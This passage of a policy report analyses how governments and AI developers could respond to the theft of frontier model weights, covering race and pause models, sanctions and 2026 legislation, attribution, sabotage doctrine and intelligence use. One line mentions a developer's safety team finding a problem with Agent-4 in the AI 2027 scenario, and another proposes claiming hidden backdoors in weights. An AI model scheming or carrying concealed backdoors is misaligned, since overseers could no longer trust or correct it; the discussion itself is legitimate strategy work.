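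These results rest on the strong assumptions that one winner takes the whole prize, that safety work always slows development, and that each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can slow down in response to a rival doing so. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when winning brings less of an advantage, and that states race harder when they are certain that superintelligence is possible. A theft could make a pause easier to sustain, because a winner that can't guard its model has less to gain. It could also intensify the race, because running a stolen frontier model might convince a doubtful government that the technology works.

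### When both sides can slow down

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager have studied how incomplete information about unequal rivals affects spending on safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete stop to full speed, instead of choosing once. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. When the leading firm's capability is beyond what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

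The outcome depends on how this risk compares with the rewards of progress. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. Between these thresholds, either can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

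In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, and both firms would prefer to keep pace with safety research. But a leader can't bring this about just by slowing down. Against a rival that always races, it earns 0.340 if it slows down briefly and 0.345 if it doesn't.

A theft could make restraint easier in this model. When the firms hold back and safety research is not too far behind, the leader first waits for its rival to catch up, and then both advance together. Stolen weights would let the rival catch up sooner.

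The secrecy that usually follows a theft works against restraint. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's models only some time after the models are finished. With the same figures and a constant risk, a firm that sticks to the safe pace earns 0.40. A firm that secretly races earns 0.34 if its rival notices at once, and up to 0.42 if its rival takes long enough to notice, so a firm can gain by cheating when detection is slow. Because these firms can respond to what they see, intelligence about what a rival is running can support restraint, whereas in the 2013 model it raised the danger for bitter enemies.

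The two economists designed the model for companies that care only about profit, though they think it might also apply to the United States and China. It assumes that safety research proceeds at a fixed speed, and it doesn't include sudden jumps in capability like the one a rival makes by stealing weights.

Whether firms stop racing depends on trust as well as visibility. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that are unsure whether their rival is a type that never stops, and that can't start again once they stop. With low trust, the firms always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms almost always stop. At moderate trust, slightly better monitoring can make the outcome worse because it lets each firm wait for the other to stop first. Much better monitoring makes stopping early possible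 again.

A government that discovers a theft knows more about its rival's abilities but probably trusts the rival less. It should be careful not to lower that trust too far. The theft shows that the rival will break rules to gain an advantage, but the rival might still stop racing if it thought a disaster was close.

### Speeding up, spending the lead or guarding the next model

A developer that has lost most of its lead may want to speed up. This makes most sense after a single theft by a rival that lacks the chips to keep up, because the developer can then regain its lead. It makes little sense if the thief can still get in, because a rival that copies every new model within a month will never be much more than a month behind, however fast the developer works. The developer should therefore find out how the thief got in before deciding to speed up.

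In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that the risk of theft weakens the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. States race in the hope of gaining a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. But a rival that can steal the leading model, and has the skill to use and improve it, is unlikely to fall that far behind.

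They illustrate this with payoffs for two states. In the view they oppose, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races, so racing is better whatever the other state does. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the added risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because domination is less likely than its advocates think.

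On the new figures, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. If its rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never the worse choice, so the case against it depends on their further argument that racing provokes the rival to race, and that deterrence or negotiation could stop the rival from racing. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. A confirmed theft weakens their argument somewhat, because it suggests that the rival is already trying hard to catch up.

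The developer could instead use its remaining lead for safety work. The argument for this is that the next model may be more dangerous than the rival, and that extra months studying the current model are hard to replace later. The argument against is that two months may be too short to solve anything but long enough for the rival to overtake the developer.

When the developer uses those months also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and that a bad result is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. A developer with two months to spare may do better to save them for responding to a bad test result than to use them for routine work. OpenBrain's safety team needed that time when it found the problem with Agent-4.

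Guarding the next model more tightly is easier to justify, since planners who assume theft should already be doing it. Confirmation adds details of how the thief got in and may persuade managers to accept more inconvenience from security measures. This matters more when a developer has more to lose. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling and distillation. A single theft of the newest model could erase most of that lead.

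The main objection is that protecting models against a superpower could take years of extreme focus and drive away many of the foreign researchers whom American companies depend on. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* and consider it implausible that companies could achieve such protection. They say Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most of these companies. They would settle for security that stops well-funded terrorists and disloyal insiders.

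But their argument is only against complete protection, and gives a developer no reason to leave open a route that a thief has just used. They also suggest a cheaper measure, in which developers announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors, whether or not this is true, so that a thief would have to worry about using its copy.

### Giving defenders the stolen model

If a rival has stolen an unreleased model, the developer has less reason to keep it from defenders. The safest way to help them is to give selected organisations access, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. The developer can withdraw that access if the report of the theft turns out to be false.

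Selling access to everyone would reach more defenders, but also criminals, who would try to get around the safeguards, and other states, which could distil the model. Publishing the weights would also let organisations scan code they can't send to an outside company, but it would give the same ability to anyone looking for a way to attack them, and nobody could take the weights back.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that publishing the weights of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. They argue that terrorists and other hostile groups are far more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons. On this view, theft by one state is a poor reason to publish, because publication would give the model to many groups that still don't have it. *AI 2027* illustrates how selling access differs from publishing weights.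 OpenBrain sells access to a model called Agent-3-mini, whose safeguards hold up well on the company's own servers, but officials believe that terrorists with the weights might have a significant chance of destroying civilisation.

The warning is most convincing for models that are good at biology. If a model's main danger is hacking, publication would also help people find and fix flaws. But fixes are slow to reach users, so publication would probably still help attackers more at first.

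If the rival's copy leaked, the model would be available to everyone and the developer would have to reconsider its release plans. Defenders would then benefit from any head start that early access had given them. This is a good reason to give selected defenders access soon after a credible report of theft, even if the developer does not plan a wider release.

### The calls to slow down

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, he replied "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

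In September Amodei called for developers to slow the advance of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh write that critics warned government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established companies.

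A confirmed theft would weaken the case for one developer or country to slow down alone. In the earlier example, a developer that could safely wait 8 months can wait only 2 after a theft, and a rival building on the stolen weights could overtake it during any longer pause. Opponents of a slowdown could also point to a specific rival, as they did in *AI 2027*.

If a rival holds stolen weights, the case for slowing down together gets stronger in some ways. The leader gains less from racing if it can't keep its models to itself. The rival now runs a model as dangerous as the leader's and has its own reasons to fear an accident. Slowing down would also give developers time to improve security. If a developer builds models faster than it can secure them, its rival may get those models too.

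An agreement to pause development would be harder to reach after a theft. Hendrycks and colleagues object to a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A proven theft would make that suspicion more reasonable. A rival could also keep using the stolen weights during a pause, and inspectors would struggle to find a few files on a military network.

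Large data centres would be easier to find than a copy of the weights, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think satellites can readily detect them. An agreement that limited the training of more powerful models would therefore be easier to check than one that required the rival to delete its copy. The rival would keep the stolen model, but the model would matter less as defenders fixed the flaws it could find. Negotiators who insisted on getting the copy back first would probably get neither the copy nor a limit on training.

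### The Soviet bomb and Klaus Fuchs

The United States faced a similar question about pace in 1949, when it lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August, though the CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos with the British team. On 24 January 1950 he confessed to passing secrets to the Soviet Union, and the British authorities arrested him on 2 February. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors, so Fuchs's information was more like stolen research secrets than stolen weights.

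Historians generally credit the Soviet test with starting the American debate about whether to build a hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers under Robert Oppenheimer recommended against a crash programme. On 31 January 1950 Truman nevertheless ordered work on the weapon to continue. Fuchs was arrested two days later, so most accounts give his confession little or no part in the decision. American leaders were responding to the Soviet bomb itself, and didn't need to know how the Soviets had got it.

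The confession had more influence on the pace of the work. Fuchs had attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1946, and defence officials feared that the Soviet Union had been working on one ever since. They pressed for an all-out effort, and on 10 March Truman made the programme a matter of the highest urgency.

The officials knew what Fuchs could have passed on but not what the Soviet Union had done with it. The design discussed at the 1946 conference turned out not to work. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, using an idea from 1951, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one three years later.

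## Accusing, punishing or sabotaging the holder, and the cost of error

A developer can patch software and move its release dates without being sure who took the weights, but a government has to identify the thief before acting against it. If it identifies the wrong state, or if nobody took anything, it may start a conflict for no reason. Even a justified response may leave the rival's copy of the weights intact.

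### Five responses

The next table lists responses from mildest to most severe. Each ratio compares the harm a response does if it is mistaken with the good it does if it is justified. The ratios are invented, but the certainty each response requires is calculated from them using the earlier rule, which divides the harm by the sum of the harm and the good.

| Response | Harm if mistaken, against good if justified | Certainty needed | Can the government reverse it? | Effect on the copy |
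|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest | 1 to 1 | 50% | Mostly | None |
| Public accusation | 2 to 1 | 67% | It can retract the charge but not the publicity | None |
| Sanctions and export controls | 3 to 1 | 75% | Yes, but lost trade stays lost | Fewer chips to run it on |
| Cyber operation | 9 to 1 | 90% | Partly | Deletes or damages the copies it reaches |
| Physical attack | 99 to 1 | 99% | No | Destroys machines, and any copies stored only there |

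Accusing, punishing or sabotaging the holder is unlikely to get the weights back, because they fit on a few disk drives and the rival can easily make more copies. Recovery is realistic only if police can seize the drives from an insider or a courier before anyone passes the files on.

A private protest can still be useful. The victim could warn the rival not to use the copy against hospitals or power grids, and ask it to guard the files well, since neither government would want criminals to get them. American diplomats have used private channels over distillation. On 24 April 2026 the State Department reportedly told them to warn other governments about three Chinese laboratories, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

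Anyone who publicly accuses a rival has to convince people who can't see the secret evidence. The accusation may also remove one of the rival's reasons for restraint. A rival that fears exposure will use its copy of the weights sparingly, but it can use them more freely once it has suffered the diplomatic consequences.

An accusation may have few consequences. When the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of distilling Anthropic's Fable, Moonshot credited its model's performance to its own design changes. By mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on its export blacklist over distillation, according to the newsletter post *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). An accused distiller can also dispute who owns the data in AI systems, a question Johnson (2026) called "fraught" in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling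 Anthropic’s Fable*. A state caught with a developer's own files would have a weaker defence.

A cyber operation is the mildest response that can reach the stolen files. Hackers could delete them, or alter them slightly so that the model works badly and the rival stops trusting it. But they would have to find every copy, including any on offline drives, and they could never be sure they had. The rival might also mistake the intrusion for the start of a wider attack.

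Bombing data centres would temporarily limit what the rival could do with its copy. But a state needs far fewer chips to run a model than to train one, so it could move the copy to other machines. If the rival has nuclear weapons, even 99% certainty that it holds the weights might not justify the risk of war.

### What the law covered in 2026

American lawmakers concentrated on distillation in 2026, and their proposals fit stolen weights poorly. The main bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republicans introduced on 15 April. It would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign organisations that had extracted the abilities of American models, and the department would publish their names. Officials would then decide whether to add later offenders to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that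 American firms may not supply without a licence. The president could also freeze offenders' assets in the United States.

The bill's opening statement mentions model weights, but its legal definition probably doesn't cover their theft. It defines an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities to build or improve another model, "where such querying" breaks the owner's rules on access. A thief who copies files from a server doesn't query the model. A state that uses its copy for hacking also isn't building another model. A lawyer could argue that breaking into a server circumvents "technical" controls, which the definition also mentions, but the word "querying" makes that argument difficult.

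The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues by contrast that the definition is too broad because it relies heavily on violations of companies' terms of service. Both criticisms can be right, since the bill could cover a researcher who breaks a contract but not a spy who steals model weights.

The think tank also says that existing laws on hacking and trade secrets are probably not enough to stop industrial-scale distillation. These laws fit stolen weights better. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) points out that nobody has settled whether a model's outputs count as trade secrets. A developer could make that claim much more easily for weights, which it keeps secret and spends heavily to produce. Executive Order 13694 also allows sanctions on people who use hacking to take economic resources for commercial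 advantage. American officials therefore already have a legal basis for punishing many weight thefts, though prosecutors would struggle to bring a defendant in China to trial.

The next table gives the position of the main measures in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Does it cover weight theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April; its sponsor proposed adding it to the annual defence bill in June | Probably not |
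| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Issued on 23 April | No; it promises help against distillation and sets no penalties |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Two representatives introduced it on 22 October; a House committee has it | No; it would create voluntary standards |
| Commerce Department rule on computing power abroad | In force since 19 November | No, but it limits the chips available to a thief |
| Three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment | Congressional leaders cleared them for the final defence bill in early December | No, but they would have a similar effect |

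The June proposal, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), kept the same definition of an attack but moved the assessment and the public list to the Commerce Department. Unless Congress passes the bill, alone or as part of another, before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. They have political support. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China groups some of its recommendations under the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". The milder AI Cyber Defense Act would have a federal standards agency and the industry agree on what a distillation attack is and how to prevent one, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

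The chip measures are closer to taking effect, and they don't require proof of a theft. The November rule restricts Chinese developers' rental of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, a loophole described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to people who spoke to Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that bills that would further restrict chips and chipmaking equipment had been cleared for the defence package.

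Chip controls are useful whether or not a rival has stolen a model, because they limit how many copies of a stolen model it can run and slow its own research if it has stolen nothing. A government that has already imposed them therefore gains little by confirming a theft, unless the confirmation persuades reluctant allies to join in. The controls also give the rival more reason to steal, because they make it harder for it to train an equally good model itself.

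Sanctions on a particular organisation depend more on intelligence, although the legal standard is low. To put a company on the Entity List, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests, or may well do so. They could meet that standard at a probability well below the 75% in the table, so the law could allow sanctions that are not worth imposing.

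Just Security proposes to raise the pressure on distillers in stages: first placement on the Entity List, then a ban on renting them American computing power and sanctions on individuals, and finally a freeze on the companies' assets. At each stage the government would say what the distillers must do to end the punishment. This makes sense for distillation, because an American developer can check its own traffic to see whether the distillers' queries have stopped. With stolen weights, nobody can check whether the rival has deleted every copy. Negotiators might do better to demand something they can observe, such as an end to a hacking campaign.

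Sanctions can also hurt the United States even if the accusation is true. Beijing could cut off exports of rare earths, metals used in many magnets and weapons, and Just Security warns that the United States has little capacity to separate the heavier ones itself. The Chinese companies might escape much of the damage, since some have created new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of an earlier listing.

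### Punishing the right state

Punishing a theft might discourage the next one, though it can't undo the first. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2020), Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky model a defender who faces several possible attackers. Each attacker weighs the gain from attacking against the risk of retaliation. After an attack, the defender has only an unreliable clue to who did it. It wants to punish the guilty attacker and nobody else, so it retaliates only when the clue makes it sure enough of who is guilty.

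In this model, if one state attacks more often, it becomes the natural suspect, and the others can attack with less risk. Suppose a clue that points to Russia is three times as likely to appear if Russia stole the weights as if China did. A government that initially thought the two equally likely would now be 75% sure that Russia did it. If it had initially thought China four times as likely as Russia, it would be only 43% sure, so Russia would have less to fear.

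Detecting more attacks strengthens deterrence if the defender still identifies the culprits as well as before. Deterrence also improves when there are fewer false alarms, or when an agency reports nothing in cases where it would otherwise have named the wrong state.

Better detection can weaken deterrence when the additional thefts it reveals are hard to attribute. Suppose two rivals are equally likely to steal weights, and a government retaliates only when it is at least 77% sure which one did. At first its agency detects 40 of every 100 thefts and names the right thief in 38 of those. The government retaliates in all 40 cases, so a thief has a 38% chance of being punished.

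The agency then buys sensors that detect another 40 thefts but don't identify the thieves. It guesses who committed them and is right about 20. If the government can't tell these guesses from the good reports, it knows only that the agency is right in 58 cases out of 80, or about 73%. The government then stops retaliating, and a thief's risk of retaliation falls from 38% to zero. The agency could prevent this by labeling its guesses.

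Baliga and his co-authors also warn against seeking too much certainty. Suppose the agency detects 80 thefts in 100 and names the right thief in 64, so its reports are 80% reliable. If the government retaliates after every report, a thief has a 64% chance of punishment. Further inquiry then divides the reports into 40 that are 95% reliable and 40 that are 65% reliable. If the government retaliates only after the more reliable reports, it punishes the wrong state twice instead of 16 times, but a thief's chance of punishment falls to 38%.

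Whether better deterrence justifies mistaken punishments depends on the punishment. A government might accept 16 mistaken diplomatic protests, but it shouldn't accept 16 mistaken airstrikes. A defender also deters better if it can commit in advance to how it will respond, although the best commitment doesn't always involve retaliating more after every kind of evidence.

Even a government that knows the culprit may have reason to stay quiet. *Strategic Aspects of Cyberattack, Attribution, and Blame* (2017), by Benjamin Edwards, Alexander Furnas, Stephanie Forrest and Robert Axelrod, models one side choosing whether to attack and the other choosing whether to blame it. Blaming an attacker who is vulnerable to blame hurts the attacker and helps the victim, but a victim who blames any other attacker ends up worse off than if it had said nothing. The attacker knows whether it is vulnerable, but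 the victim may not.

Suppose an accusation gains the victim 2 points if the attacker is vulnerable to it and loses the victim 3 points if not. The victim should then accuse only if it is more than 60% sure that the attacker is vulnerable. A government that is certain who stole the weights, but sees only an even chance that an accusation would hurt the thief, should tolerate the theft, at least in public. It would learn more by finding out how the rival's trading partners would react than by doing more forensic work on the break-in, which wouldn't change its decision.

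Edwards and his co-authors also show how an accident or a troublemaking third party can upset a peaceful relationship. If weights were stolen, a third state could plant evidence to turn two stronger rivals against each other. This would be easy if the victim always blamed the most likely suspect.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter each other in another way, by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects before they succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain lasting dominance through AI far beyond human ability, its rivals sabotage the attempt. Since every state expects this, none should try. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already roughly in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy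 to sabotage.

They propose an escalation that starts with spying and covert interference with a rival's training runs, moves to open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's power supply, and ends with physical attacks on the data centre itself. To make the threat more stable, they recommend that states explain these steps to each other beforehand, build large data centres away from cities and let rivals verify more of what they are doing.

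A state might trigger such an attack if it used the stolen weights to automate its own AI research and pull ahead of everyone else, but the theft alone would not trigger one. The saboteur therefore has to know what the rival is doing with the copy, where, and how close it is to success. In the earlier chain of claims, the agency put the probability that the rival had a working copy at 0.72 and the probability of this kind of specific use at 0.30. If the saboteur waits for better evidence, the rival's project may succeed first.

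Critics have focused on how MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that it looks more like preventive war. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM it would strike first, based on a judgement about what its rival may soon be able to build. A state that expects such a strike also has reason to hide, spread out or harden its computers.

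In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold makes the related objection that states can't see each other's progress well enough. A state might attack a harmless project, or miss a dangerous one that relied on a clever method instead of a huge data centre. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks the trigger would come too late. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that states need clearer limits at an earlier stage that they can monitor.

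Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a threat can deter even if nobody knows exactly where the limit lies, and that a capable intelligence service can learn a good deal about a large AI project. They also think the alternatives are worse, because a state that rules out sabotage must either hope its rival stops or accept the rival's dominance.

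The point about visibility is persuasive for training runs that need tens of thousands of chips and a power station, but weaker for a stolen copy, which might run in an ordinary data centre among other work. Sabotage may therefore be a plausible threat against a rival's attempt to build a successor, but a poor one against its use of the copy for hacking.

No superpower is publicly known to have wrecked another's AI project, so planners have had to rely on games. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies racing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the game's organisers' experience of 43 games over four years. Cybersecurity was repeatedly critical, and players often reached international agreements that then came under strain. In the scenario *AI 2027*, which also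 drew on tabletop exercises, American retaliation for the theft of the AI model Agent-2 raises tension but does not stop the thief.

Such games can expose practical gaps. For example, a president's advisers may discover that nobody knows whom to call at the developer. Planners can't use the games to estimate how often a theft would succeed or lead to war, because the rules and the referee largely determine that, and the players don't face real consequences. If everyone knows that the theft happened, the game also leaves out the problem of acting on a doubtful report. Organisers could run the same game twice with identical evidence, once where the theft happened and once where it didn't, and compare the harm from the players' choices.

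### When a mistake costs more

In the earlier example, a needless strong response counted as a loss of 60. That may be about right for sanctions, but the loss from sabotage or an airstrike could be far larger. The next table raises the figure to 200 and keeps the other figures the same.

| Action | Cost if the rival has the weights | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 100 | 0 |
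| Theft-robust measures | 40 | 10 |
| Strong response | 25 | 200 |

If the theft is real, the strong response still saves 15 compared with theft-robust measures. If there was no theft, it now wastes 190 instead of 50, so the threshold rises from 0.77 to 190/205, or about 0.93. The better source in the earlier example gave a posterior probability of 0.92, which is now too low to justify the strong response.

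Over 1,000 cases, acting on 300 true reports would prevent losses of 4,500, and acting on 25 false alarms would cause losses of 4,750. Planners who acted on every report would therefore do slightly worse than if they had no source. If they waited for a second, independent source of the same quality, they would act on only 180 of the 500 real thefts, but also on only about one false alarm, and would gain about 2.5 per case. If the second source shared half of the first one's weaknesses, the posterior probability would be 0.94, barely above the threshold.

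These figures assume that the strong response works. Suppose instead that half the time it destroys the rival's only copy and the loss is 25, and half the time the rival has a backup and retaliates, raising the loss to 60. The average loss is then 42.5, which is worse than the 40 for theft-robust measures, so even certainty about the theft would not justify the strong response. A government should therefore ask its spies whether they know about any backups before it asks them whether the rival has the weights.

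The American attack on Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, shows how damaging a strike based on doubtful evidence can be. On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. On 20 August, American cruise missiles destroyed the factory. The CIA had a soil sample from near the site in which a laboratory had found EMPTA, a chemical that can be used to make the nerve agent VX, and reports that linked the factory to Osama bin Laden.

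American officials apparently didn't know that a Sudanese businessman, Salah Idris, had bought the factory a few months before the attack. They froze his American bank accounts, then released the money in 1999 after he sued. A chemist hired by Idris's lawyers found no EMPTA in samples from the ruins. President Clinton and his advisers continued to defend the attack, but the 9/11 Commission wrote in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

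The missiles killed a night watchman and destroyed a major source of Sudan's medicines. Germany's ambassador at the time later guessed that the loss of medicines had caused tens of thousands of deaths. He had no count to support that figure, so it only suggests how large the indirect harm might have been. The United States could give Idris his money back, but it couldn't restore the factory's production or undo the strike.

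A soil sample can at least show that a particular chemical was present, but a data centre looks the same from above whether it is running a stolen American model, a Chinese model or a weather forecast. If missiles destroy it, investigators may lose the files that could have shown whether the report was right.

### The June 2026 controls

A government that acts on an uncertain report can also do damage at home. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws, and Fable 5 is a consumer version with safeguards against that use.

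| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Week of 8 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The government ordered Anthropic to let only US citizens use either model; Anthropic disabled both for everyone |
| 26 June | The government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Anthropic said that the government had lifted the controls on both models |
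| 1 July | Anthropic began restoring access |

Semafor reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report relied on one unnamed person and didn't identify the group. It was unclear how the group had got in or how the White House had found out. Nobody has publicly confirmed or refuted the suspicion.

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave a different explanation on 13 June. He said the government had received a warning that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic's Amodei had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the problem. A person close to the White House told Semafor that the warning came from Amazon, which would not discuss the details. Both explanations could be true, because Semafor's source called the Chinese connection only part of the reason.

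*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the government had given it no clear reason for the order. Anthropic had shut out everyone because it couldn't establish all its users' nationalities in the time allowed. The order would also have barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models.

Fable 5's customers lost the model for 19 days. The loss of Mythos 5 mattered more for security, because defenders could use it to find flaws. The "trusted" American organisations in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (Reuters, in the South China Morning Post, 2026) were without it for two weeks, and other users waited longer. Two weeks is roughly a tenth of the four to seven months that AISI thinks defenders have to prepare.

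These losses might have been worth accepting if the group was using an account. Shutting down the models would have ended that access and any distillation that depended on it. But if the government had known which account it was and told Anthropic, the company could have closed that account instead, with much smaller losses.

If the group had copied the weights, it could have kept running the model after the shutdown, while defenders lost access. The government would then have had good reason to give Mythos 5 to more defenders instead. Officials therefore needed to know whether the group had an account or a copy of the weights, which they could not have learned from a report that it had "accessed" the model.

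## Using the intelligence without losing its source

In June 2026 officials gave Anthropic no clear reason for their order to shut foreigners out of its models. Governments often keep such reasons even from people who need them, because an explanation can show a rival how its secret was learned. Suppose only six people in a foreign service know that it has stolen a model, and the victim suddenly starts preparing for an attack by that model. The service now has six suspects, and it may also change its codes or move the copy to a network that nobody is monitoring.

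Acting on a fact is more likely to expose its source when few people know that fact. Dozens of engineers may know that their agency has an American model, while only a few know which hospitals or power companies the agency plans to attack with it. The details that help defenders most are therefore often the riskiest to act on.

### Weighing the gain against the loss

American military planners call this comparison an intelligence gain/loss assessment. They weigh the expected benefit of using the information against the future reporting they might lose.

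After a report from the better source, the probability of theft is 0.92. Based on the earlier cost table, the expected loss is then about 38 with theft-robust measures and 28 with the strong response. The strong response therefore reduces the expected loss by 10, and is worthwhile only if the expected loss from exposing the source is below 10.

To estimate that loss, planners multiply the extra chance of exposure by the value of everything the source would still have reported. If that future reporting is worth 40, they should choose the strong response only if it adds less than 25 percentage points to the chance of losing the source. They count only the extra chance because a rival may catch an informant or replace a phone anyway.

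Officials also need to ask what they are saving the source for. If a source will survive only one use, and every use would bring the same benefit, the government gains nothing by waiting and might lose the source in the meantime. Holding back makes sense if a more valuable use is likely, or if the source regularly supplies information that officials can use without putting it at risk.

Delay also shrinks the gain. In the earlier example, the strong response saved 5 after a real theft, instead of 15, when only two of the copy's six useful months were left. Its average advantage at a probability of 0.92 then drops from 10 to about 0.8, which would justify almost no risk to the source.

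The calculation is very different for an organisation that has taken no precautions. At a probability of 0.92, its expected loss is about 92 if it changes nothing, and persuading it to adopt theft-robust measures reduces that loss by about 55. These measures also reveal less than a strong response would, because security planners have recommended them to everyone for years. An agency that wants to use its report safely should probably start with the organisations that ignored this advice.

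An intelligence agency has reason to be too cautious about issuing a warning, because it bears the loss of an informant but not the harm to a hospital that the warning might have prevented. The developer has the opposite bias, since it benefits from the warning and loses nothing if the informant is exposed. Someone responsible for both protecting sources and preventing harm, such as the president's national security staff, should decide whether to issue the warning.

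### Five ways to use a report

The choices below run from the most secret to the most public.

| Choice | Who can act | What the rival can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the report | The agency and a few senior officials | Nothing |
| Act behind another plausible reason | Officials, and developers who accept the stated reason | Little, if the reason would have led to the same action anyway |
| Brief a few cleared people at the developer | The developer's leaders and part of its security team | Little, unless it has an informant there or sees what they change |
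| Warn defenders without saying why | Makers and operators of software | That somebody is worried about particular flaws or methods |
| Accuse the rival publicly | Everyone, including allies and customers | That the victim knows, and perhaps how |

An agency that holds back the report can keep watching the rival. This is most useful when the agency knows that the rival has a copy of the weights but not what the copy is for. Anthropic's experience with distillation gives some idea of what watching can reveal. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes how the company found a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and so could follow the operation from data collection to launch. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected its campaign within 24 hours. A rival that reacts so quickly to a product launch would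 probably react just as fast to a sign that it had been discovered.

Anyone who wants to hide that they are acting on secret intelligence needs another reason that people would believe. Developers had plenty of such reasons in 2026. After Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's internal code and Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems, any laboratory could have rebuilt its network security without surprising anyone. Cancelling a release or cutting off a single foreign supplier would be harder to explain without revealing the secret.

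Briefing the developer lets it identify the stolen version and look for how the thief got access. But an employee may have been involved, and a careless briefing could warn the thief. Telling more people also makes a leak more likely. If each person has a 1% chance of giving the secret away, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 10 people and 39% with 50. If future reporting from the source is worth 40 and the briefings gain 10, the agency could tell at most 28 people before the expected loss exceeded the gain. The volunteers who maintain open-source software are too numerous to brief within that limit, and many of them live abroad and have no security clearance.

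The people on the list also have to give orders they can't explain. If a security chief tells engineers to run an old, unreleased model over hospital software without saying why, the engineers may put the job behind work that looks more urgent.

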